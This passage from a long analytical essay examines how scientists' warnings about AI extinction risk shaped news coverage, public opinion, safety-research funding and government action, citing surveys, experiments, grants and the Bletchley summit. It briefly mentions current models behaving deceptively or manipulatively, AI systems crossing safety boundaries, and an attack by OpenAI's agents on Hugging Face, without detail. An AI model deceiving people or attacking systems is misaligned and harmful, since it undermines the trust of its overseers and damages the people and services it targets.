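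Support for safety research is much broader. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of respondents thought that society should give it more or much more priority, and only 17 percent of respondents in Field's survey agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Similarly, some people who signed the 2015 letter asking for research later refused to sign the one asking for a pause. But answering "more" doesn't specify how much. The *Science* article estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, so a researcher who would be content with 5 percent gives the same answer as Bengio and Hinton, who want a third of the research budget.

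## Effects on news coverage and public opinion

Few people read open letters or surveys of AI researchers, so most of the public hears of scientists' warnings through the news, if at all. A warning could change public opinion in three steps. A well-known name gets it into the news, the coverage makes people think about the danger more often, and repeated coverage changes what some of them believe. Researchers have mostly measured these steps separately.

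### Famous names and the news

A small number of experts get most of the media attention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study of 30 years of American and British reporting, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. Reporters also favoured experts from industry over academics.

Hundreds of researchers signed the 2023 pause letter early, but Struckman and Kupiec observed that the public learned the opinions of only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark. They believe the experts' signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. If so, the unfamiliar names may have mattered to editors even though most readers never saw them, but Struckman and Kupiec did not test this.

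Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find where the public's idea of AI risk came from. They used the social amplification of risk theory, which holds that people's fear of a hazard depends on who talks about it and how the message spreads, as well as on the damage it does. They found that Twitter users mostly associated AI risk with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Hawking gave his BBC interview. They concluded that experts speaking in public had shaped the perception of risk, since no AI disaster had occurred that could have shaped it.

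The absence of a disaster is a good reason to take this conclusion seriously. With nuclear power, by contrast, it is hard to separate the effect of experts' warnings from that of Chernobyl. But Twitter users are not representative of the public, and the progress in AI that Selman described may have alarmed both the experts and their audience.

News coverage of AI was already growing when the scientists issued their warnings in 2014. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured the share of New York Times articles that mentioned AI each year from 1986 to 2016. The share was lowest in 1995 and began to rise sharply in late 2009, five years before Hawking's warnings. This is compatible with Neri and Cozman's result if the scientists changed what people associated with AI more than how often newspapers wrote about it.

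The rise also began within months of the Times' front-page story about the panel Horvitz had chaired. By timing alone, that story is more likely to have caused the growth than anything Hawking said, but one article is very unlikely to have sustained the newspaper's coverage for seven years.

### Articles before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and his colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI that 18 popular English-language news sites published in equal periods before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as someone warning someone else, and compared the two periods.

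The sites published an average of 132 of these articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it. The share with at least one sentence about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. These figures imply that the number of articles mentioning danger grew from about 300 in the six months before the launch to about 2,260 in the six months after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the later number would still have been about 1,900. Roughly four fifths of the increase therefore came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole, and the rest from articles being more likely to mention danger.

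The tone did change, however, with words of warning becoming about three times as common relative to other language about AI. Two people read 400 randomly chosen sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. In the rest, AI was neutral or helped to prevent the harm. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to specific worries such as fraud and cheating in exams, though vague references to the threat from AI also roughly doubled.

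The pause letter reached the press about two months before the end of the period, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on the second-to-last day. Both may have added some warnings to the coverage, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from ChatGPT's. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused the changes.

Studies of other newspapers found a similar pattern. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) compared European and American headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that coverage increased and became more negative. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks increased most in the Swedish press from January 2023, while articles about long-term risks increased only modestly. The increase began before the pause letter, so the letter cannot have started it. Most of the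 Swedish articles made no argument about risk.

By the end of May 2023, the idea of human extinction from AI was familiar enough to joke about. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) described a cartoon in which a man in a pub has heard that AI could kill humans within two years and is relieved that he can stop worrying about climate change.

News articles about AI's harms rarely mentioned existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that were published between January 2022 and October 2024 and reported at least one harm or risk of AI. About half dealt with risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third with legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. An existential risk, a category that included loss of control, was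 mentioned in 7.2 percent. The figure was 9.1 percent in right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent in left-wing ones.

These percentages are approximate because Allaham and colleagues had an AI model sort the articles. They checked 1,060 of its decisions, and about 15 percent were plainly wrong. They also had to leave out most paywalled articles. An average over almost three years can hide a few weeks of heavy coverage, which is the effect a joint statement would be most likely to have. Their data end in October 2024, before the superintelligence statement of 2025 and the warnings of 2026.

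### Whether people thought about AI more often

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that works to raise public awareness of such risks, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next century, without suggesting any answers. About 6.9 percent mentioned AI in December 2022, and 12.3 percent of a new group did in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178 percent, but the later figure is 178 percent of the earlier one, so the growth was 78 percent.

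The organisation did not attribute the increase to the letter. It thought that news about ChatGPT might explain it, and at least 80 percent of participants in each of its April surveys had heard of the chatbot. About seven in eight people still did not name AI when asked what might cause human extinction.

### Experiments on belief

In the same April surveys, the organisation showed each participant one article or video and repeated its questions afterwards. The items included Russell on CNN, Marcus on CNBC, a Time article by Yudkowsky, and a Fox News article about an AI "godfather" who thought human extinction was "not inconceivable". Participants' average estimate of the likelihood that AI would cause extinction rose after every item. It rose most, by 11 percentage points, after Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting down AI development. One of the two smallest increases, about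 4 points, followed a Time article by Yampolskiy and the organisation's founder, Otto Barten.

Asking people the same questions before and after they read an article on the danger of AI tends to exaggerate the article's effect, because they can guess what the researchers hope to find. No comparison group answered twice without reading anything, and the researchers did not ask the participants again a month later.

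Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a stronger design. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups' answers is good evidence that the headlines caused it.

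Participants who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A difference of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the others not changing their rating. The effect is small, but it came from only five headlines. Some ratings in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, and the evidence for the effect was weaker in those ratings.

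A live event might change opinions more than headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard University summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes. One of the objections Kestin raised was that language models might understand human values better because they learned from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

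About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies could proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next.

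Most of the audience did not change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The largest changes came from the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, though two people are too few to support an explanation.

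The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their estimates were already far above the average of 16.2 percent that AI researchers had given Grace and her colleagues in 2023, although the researchers' question, unlike the audience's, did not assume that companies could proceed unimpeded. Some people in the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-authored the study, so he was measuring the effect of his own talk. The study shows that a sympathetic audience can become somewhat more worried in an hour, but it is poor evidence of how the same talk would affect people who would not choose to attend.

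| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Comparison | Change in view of existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans, 50 for each item | One article or video | Their own earlier answers | Average estimated likelihood up by about 4 to 11 percentage points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Five headlines with introductions | A group that saw no headlines | AI's rated capability to cause it up by 0.28 on a five-point scale |
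| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Five headlines with introductions | A group that saw no headlines | Up by 0.25 on the five-point scale |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard event | A talk, a conversation and audience questions | Their own earlier answers | Average estimated probability up by 6.4 percentage points |

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

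Gebru, Bender and others have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* made the same objection, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. If the objection is right about individual readers, people who have just read about extinction should be less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than people who have read nothing. In the first experiment they were slightly more worried, rating AI's capability to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher on the five-point scale. The third experiment also showed a small increase, but it could easily have been due to chance.

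One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of predictions, so they corrected for the differences that would appear by luck. After the correction, there was about a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, which is right at the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The difference disappeared in the third, larger experiment. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care much less about present harms.

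But these experiments answer only part of the objection. Their results come mainly from rating scales, on which a person can give both dangers a high score. Newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so more attention to one subject can mean less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to regulation, funding and institutional agendas.

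News outlets clearly kept covering AI's present harms after they began covering extinction, since those harms appeared far more often than extinction did in the articles that Allaham and his colleagues analysed. Present harms might have received more coverage without the extinction warnings, but counting published articles cannot show whether they would have.

Critics also blame the warnings for increasing hype and investment in AI, which they say distracts people from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and interest, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. If so, the warnings and the hype grew together because they had the same cause.

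Present harms are more persuasive than extinction for mobilising the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the research firm Engagious recommended that campaigners begin with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discuss the attack on Hugging Face, and only then mention a future catastrophe. People can become slightly more inclined to believe that AI might cause extinction, as Hoes and Gilardi's readers did, and still be more willing to write to a politician about children using chatbots.

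### Does it matter who gives the warning?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a scientist's reputation. To do that, researchers would have to give several groups the same warning and change only what each group is told about it. One group might read that a Nobel laureate wrote it, another that a journalist did, and a third that scientists disagree about it.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the data from an experiment of roughly this kind. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI, and rated its credibility and their own fear of AI. With about 53 people in each of its 12 groups, the experiment could detect a large difference between two groups but could easily miss one as small as those Hoes and Gilardi found.

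Researchers have studied the effect of agreement among scientists more in other fields than in AI. According to the gateway belief model, people who learn that experts agree first update their idea of how much experts agree, and then their own opinion. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI that benefits society. Those messages were hopeful, so the result does not show that a consensus about danger would persuade people equally well. An honest message about such a consensus would also be hard to write, because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. Hearing about that disagreement could affect the public differently.

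In a study published in June 2025 and described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, although opinions of AI scientists divided less along party lines. Scientists who warn against their own field might seem more honest, or they might be viewed as negatively as the rest of the field.

In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans named AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists among the sources they trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. People who knew little about AI were more likely to rely on the companies that make it. University scientists such as Bengio therefore have an advantage over company heads with some of the public, but the people who know least about AI may be listening to company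 heads.

The outlet may also matter. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, 48 percent of those who saw Russell on CNN became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30 percent of those who saw each of the two Fox News items. Participants also trusted CNN more. But each item had only 50 viewers, so the gap comes to about nine people and could be due to chance. The items also differed in length, content and speaker, any of which might explain it.

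### Why polls cannot show the effect of a statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed American adults the statement's exact words and asked whether they agreed. It later reported in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, many said that other threats were more urgent, and 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

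This poll shows that most Americans accepted the statement when they saw it. Nobody had asked the same question in April, so the poll can't show whether the statement persuaded them or just matched what they already thought.

Other polls with the same wording gave quite different results. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, conducted for the AI Policy Institute, in which 70 percent agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent did. The YouGov result was 11 points higher than that of the poll a month earlier, but this may not mean that support had grown, because the earlier poll covered all adults rather than voters, and the sponsors and methods also differed.

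By 2025 the American public was far more concerned about AI than AI experts were, according to the Pew Research Center report *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (Gottfried, Anderson and Pasquini, 2025). *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference in Germany, when 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated possible effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. The public therefore can't simply have adopted the average expert's opinion. It might have listened to the more worried experts, or formed its own view from experience at work and online.

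A statement's effect on public opinion would be hard to identify even if pollsters asked the same question before and after it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the pause letter. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, new models, fears about jobs and several public appeals by scientists came within weeks of one another. A rise in concern during such a period could be due to any of them. The scientists were also reacting to the same incidents as the public, so concern would probably have risen even if the scientists had said nothing.

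The effect of one statement is also likely to be small compared with the error in an ordinary poll. Suppose a quarter of the public reads as much about a new letter as Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about existential risk, and reacts as strongly. The public average would rise by 0.07 points on the five-point scale (0.28 × 0.25). If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 1.1 points, two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only a change larger than about 0.10. The polls might well miss the change even though the letter had affected some people's opinions.

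Interviewing the same people before and after the letter would help researchers estimate its effect. If concern rose by six points among those who had heard of the letter and by five among those who had not, the letter might account for the one-point difference. Even that would be uncertain, because people who follow news about open letters also see more news about hacking and job cuts. Better evidence could come from a large survey that was already under way when a statement appeared without warning. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before with those who answered the day after, provided that no company released a model that week.

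The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll could also become a baseline for later polls. The institute published it together with the superintelligence statement, so respondents had answered before the public campaign began. Their answers don't measure the statement's effect, but later pollsters could compare new results with them by asking the same questions of a similar sample.

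## Effects on research funding

A statement's effect on research funding is easier to trace than its effect on public opinion, because funders usually publish the date, size and purpose of a grant, and many give a reason for it.

### The 2015 letter and Musk's gift

On 15 January 2015, four days after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter on research priorities, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In the announcement, which Robohub published as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk explained the donation by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them.

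The Future of Life Institute received nearly 300 proposals. In July it chose 37 of them to share roughly $7 million over up to three years, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same number of researchers. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for an AI policy centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of how people could keep control of AI weapons. Russell and Christiano each led a project on machines that learn what people want. Conitzer's team planned a system that could make plausible moral judgements, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, studied how a system might recognise situations its designers had not foreseen and ask a person for help. Grace (2015) reported in *New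 funding for AI Impacts* that AI Impacts received $49,310.

Musk made his gift to the Future of Life Institute after the letter, but he was already interested in the subject. He was an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had just attended the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, according to CSER (2015). He may have decided on the gift there. He explicitly cited the researchers, and the institute wrote that their agreement had moved him to give, though both were writing for the public. The money paid for the research the letter had called for, on the topics attached to it. However, the institute had organised the letter, published the list of topics and run the competition, so a close match was almost certain once it had the money.

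Musk was worried about AI and might have funded safety research without the letter, but nobody can establish whether he would have. The letter probably made it easier for him to find somewhere to give by showing that respected researchers wanted such work done. It very likely influenced when and where he gave.

The other donor, Open Philanthropy, published a much fuller account. The foundation, which spends mostly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the round (1.186 ÷ 7.186). Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million, and that the foundation's staff, with help from Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, found more good proposals than that would cover. The staff thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded the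 additional projects without the foundation's money, but expected that some would have found funding elsewhere. The grant's net effect on research was therefore somewhat smaller than the full amount.

Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the round's winners. One possible reason was that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn. The organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some applicants doubted that such a sum was worth the paperwork.

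### Government and company money since 2023

The main commitments of recent years are much larger, and the funders' reasons are more mixed.

| First announced | Commitment | Amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | US National Science Foundation grants for safe learning systems | $20 million | A technical problem in making such systems reliable |
| April 2023 | UK taskforce on foundation models | £100 million | National capability and safe use |
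| July 2023 | OpenAI's superalignment team | 20% of the computing power it had secured | Superintelligence could disempower or kill humanity |
| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund, from four AI companies and other donors | Over $10 million | A promise the companies had made at the White House |
| June 2025 | Donations to Bengio's LawZero | About $30 million | Deception and other dangerous behaviour in current models |
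| July 2025 | The UK-led Alignment Project | £15 million, later over £27 million | Control of advanced AI, and public trust |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany, for LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Recent incidents, national independence and jobs |
| During 2026 | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | On track for over $1 billion | AI progress and experts' shorter forecasts |
| October 2026 | Nvidia's computing power for British laboratories | $250 million over five years | Research on the safety and security of AI agents |

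The National Science Foundation invited applications for AI safety research in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, with Open Philanthropy paying part of the cost. It made the first awards that autumn, after months of famous warnings, so the award date alone could wrongly suggest that the funding was a response to them.

The British government announced its AI taskforce in the middle of March, before the pause letter, and announced £100 million for it four weeks after the letter reached the press. Ministers at first wanted the taskforce to help Britain build AI as well as make AI safe. Safety became its main focus over the summer, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The scientists' warnings therefore cannot explain why the government created the taskforce, but they may help explain its shift towards safety.

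Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund after scientists' public warnings about AI. They presented it as a way to keep their July 2023 promise to the White House to help outsiders find flaws in their systems. If scientists influenced the fund, they probably did so through the government.

OpenAI's own pledge is closest to the scientists' language. In it, five weeks after the extinction statement, the company wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had signed the statement and was to lead the new team with Jan Leike. Because he was also helping to direct the money, it is hard to treat the scientists' warning as an outside cause of the pledge.

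The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had already secured by July 2023, to be spread over four years. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would shrink from 20 percent of the total to 6.7 percent after one year and 2.2 percent after two. The team seems to have received less than it was promised. People familiar with it told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never been given the promised share, and Leike said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power. He and Sutskever left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The Decoder reported that Bengio later pointed to this when he explained his doubts about commercial laboratories.

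The Alignment Project began with £15 million to fund outside researchers, and by February 2026 it had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Its call for applications, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, warns that people may be unable to understand or control future systems, as the *Science* article also argues. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* justifies the spending mostly by its effect on public trust, productivity and medical scans. It also refers to a "growing global consensus" that alignment is urgent. The phrase appeals to scientists' authority without naming any statement, and it claims more agreement than the surveys support.

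OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. It said it contributed because no single organisation can make AGI safe. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian contribution of C$1 million supports four projects.

### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. This system would learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, without goals of its own, and could act as a check on AI agents that do have goals. Fortune (2025) reported that he started LawZero in response to manipulative behaviour in current models. According to LawZero, its first donors included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the institute. Fortune (2026) reported that the Gates Foundation was also backing it by January 2026.

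Canada and Germany then promised LawZero a much larger sum, $300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* mentioned Bengio's open letters and the recent warnings from researchers at AI companies alongside the award. In remarks published by LawZero (2026), the ministers mostly discussed other subjects. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted AI built "on Canadian terms", and its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned good jobs. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister for digital affairs, came closest to Bengio's argument when he called Scientist AI an alternative to agents that might prove uncontrollable. He also welcomed the gain in technological sovereignty. LawZero will spend some of the money on a computing centre in Canada and an office in Berlin.

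This case is strong on the check of fit because Canada and Germany are paying for an unusual design that Bengio had proposed. He clearly influenced them, but the evidence that his joint statements did is weaker. As a Turing Award winner with a detailed research plan and a willingness to build in both countries, he might have won the money without signing anything. The release also mentions recent incidents in which AI systems crossed safety boundaries. The attack on Hugging Face, only two months earlier, may have helped the two governments agree, but they had probably begun discussing the plan before it.

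### The largest commitments of 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety work. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the organization committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

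The foundation gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that Irving leads, $52 million of which depends on how well he hires and how much computing power he needs. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. The foundation also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to start an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into safety research. It made that decision 12 days after the first conversation.

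The foundation cites scientists' opinions among its reasons, but not open letters. It says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did. The post's author adds that rapid progress in AI, AI companies' growing revenue and daily use of the products shortened their own forecasts too. The foundation also expects many new donors soon and wants organisations ready to use their money well. It had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, so the warnings of 2023 and later cannot have given it the idea. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the danger originally seemed improbable but so large that it deserved attention anyway. The Asilomar principles later adopted this argument from expected impact.

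Nvidia's pledge shows that timing alone is weak evidence that a scientists' statement influenced funding. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) appeared on 14 October, the day after 400 scientists published their containment letter. The letter almost certainly did not cause the pledge, because a company can hardly plan five years of support for British laboratories overnight. Nvidia is also giving computing power instead of cash, and since it makes the chips, the gift may cost it much less than the announced $250 million.

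### How much money safety research gets

No official statistic covers spending on AI safety. The best documented figure is Coefficient Giving's for 2026, which includes security work and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) as well as research. It counts money in the year the foundation promises it, although Epoch AI, for example, will spend its grant over three years. The figure is easy to confuse with the more than $1 billion that *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported for 2025, which covered all of the foundation's causes, including global health and farm animals.

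Other donors' plans for 2026 are less certain. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct about $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million, Macroscopic Ventures $100 million, and several smaller funders about $80 million between them. In millions of dollars, the total is

1,000 + 350 + 250 + 100 + 80 = 1,780

or about $1.8 billion. Some of this is double counting, because funders give to one another. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, whose budgets the companies don't publish.

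Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, far less than OpenAI alone spent on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing that year, including about $5 billion for research and development. Coefficient Giving's commitments equaled about 3.4 percent of the research and development portion.

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For OpenAI, a third of the $5 billion it spent on research in 2024, excluding salaries, would have been about $1.7 billion, almost as much as all these donors together may give in 2026. The donors' money would not count towards the target, which concerns how companies and public funders divide their own budgets. OpenAI may have spent a good deal on safety within its $5 billion, but outsiders cannot check how much.

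### Who pays for the warnings

Donors have also funded the organisations that issue the warnings. Musk's 2015 gift went to the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter he cited. Since 2021 the institute has relied largely on one gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, which it valued at more than $600 million. It later organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022, the year before the center published the extinction statement.

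Critics describe a circular process in which donors who fear extinction fund organisations that share the fear, the organisations collect scientists' signatures, and politicians treat the result as the independent judgement of science. The Decoder pointed out that many of LawZero's first donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and that tends to focus on dramatic long-term dangers. According to Smith, critics in the AI industry who think safety fears are exaggerated attack Coefficient Giving over its ties to the same movement.

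The circle of people involved in the early funding was small. In its account of the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy disclosed that one of its staff was a friend and former colleague of a man who helped run the grant competition. Soares, whose institute had applied, shared a house with two Open Philanthropy analysts.

Berger replied that somebody has to pay. He told Smith that governments move slowly, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack both majority support among voters and a market. Without philanthropy, he said, organisations like Redwood would not exist.

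The order of events is weak evidence against the suspicion that funding shapes what scientists say. Bengio signed the two statements of 2023 two years before anyone donated to LawZero, so those donations cannot have prompted him to sign. Vardi was awarded $69,000 in the 2015 round for a meeting on AI and the future of work, and still told Struckman and Kupiec that he rejected almost every line of the institute's pause letter. Funding more plausibly affects which scientists are heard. A researcher who already fears a loss of control can find a foundation to pay for full-time work on it, and then has more time to write, organise and speak. This makes scientists' concern more visible even if none of them has changed their mind or said anything insincere.

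Employees and investors at Anthropic and OpenAI expect to become very rich when the companies go public, and many plan to give away part of the money. One estimate in Smith's article puts the new charitable assets at $370 billion. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion. A newer criticism, from The Next Web, is that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood, for instance, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents while relying on a foundation that hopes to attract these donors.

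Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies. This addresses favouritism, but The Next Web's point would hold even if the foundation treated both companies alike. That concern is also the opposite of the older complaint that donors who fear extinction might reward scientists for exaggerating the danger. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would lose money if a warning led to a long halt, and might prefer research that lets development continue.

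## Effects on governments and legislation

Governments hear from companies, voters, campaigners and foreign allies as well as from scientists, so it is harder to isolate one letter's influence on a law than on a grant. But ministers and legislators produce dated speeches, bills and orders, which are enough to apply the four checks of timing, explicit citation, fit and rival causes.

### The statements of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

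The first politicians to take up the pause letter were twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act, who published their own letter in April 2023, about three weeks after the pause letter reached the press. They thought some of the signatories' claims were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit, rather than asking laboratories to stop training large models as the signatories had.

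Britain held a summit on AI safety, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced on 7 June 2023. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and their joint account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement six days later, and Sunak responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The statement could have influenced the decision to hold a summit, but the eight days between the two announcements is very little time to plan a meeting of world leaders, and Sunak had already discussed the danger with the companies.

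Von der Leyen read the statement to the European Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in full on 26 October, in the speech announcing the AI Safety Institute, and credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger yet. Both may have chosen the statement over the much longer pause letter because its 22 words fit easily into a speech. Neither speech shows that the statement changed a decision, since Sunak had announced the summit months earlier and the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021.

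At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories of the extinction statement had asked only for the risk to become a global priority, so almost any serious response would have met their request. The summit's agenda is stronger evidence of the scientists' influence, because British officials restricted it largely to misuse and loss of control. An official who had followed only ordinary public concerns would probably have put jobs and fraud first, and more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the agenda left out the harms people were already suffering. However, the heads of the AI companies had been giving ministers the same warnings as the scientists, so it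 is unclear from the agenda which group ministers listened to.

No government imposed the pause. The new institutes came closer to meeting the pause letter's secondary requests for public money and expert oversight, but they are not regulators. Britain's institute tests models and publishes research, but it cannot forbid a release and depends on others for access to models. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the Trump administration lifted a block in October 2026 that had kept American models from the institute, allowing it to test them early again. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit and removed "safety" from its name in 2025.

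The technology itself is the strongest alternative explanation for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed both ministers and scientists. Rishi Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in a new industry. The scientists probably did more to shape what the summit discussed than to bring it about.

### The report that governments asked Bengio to lead

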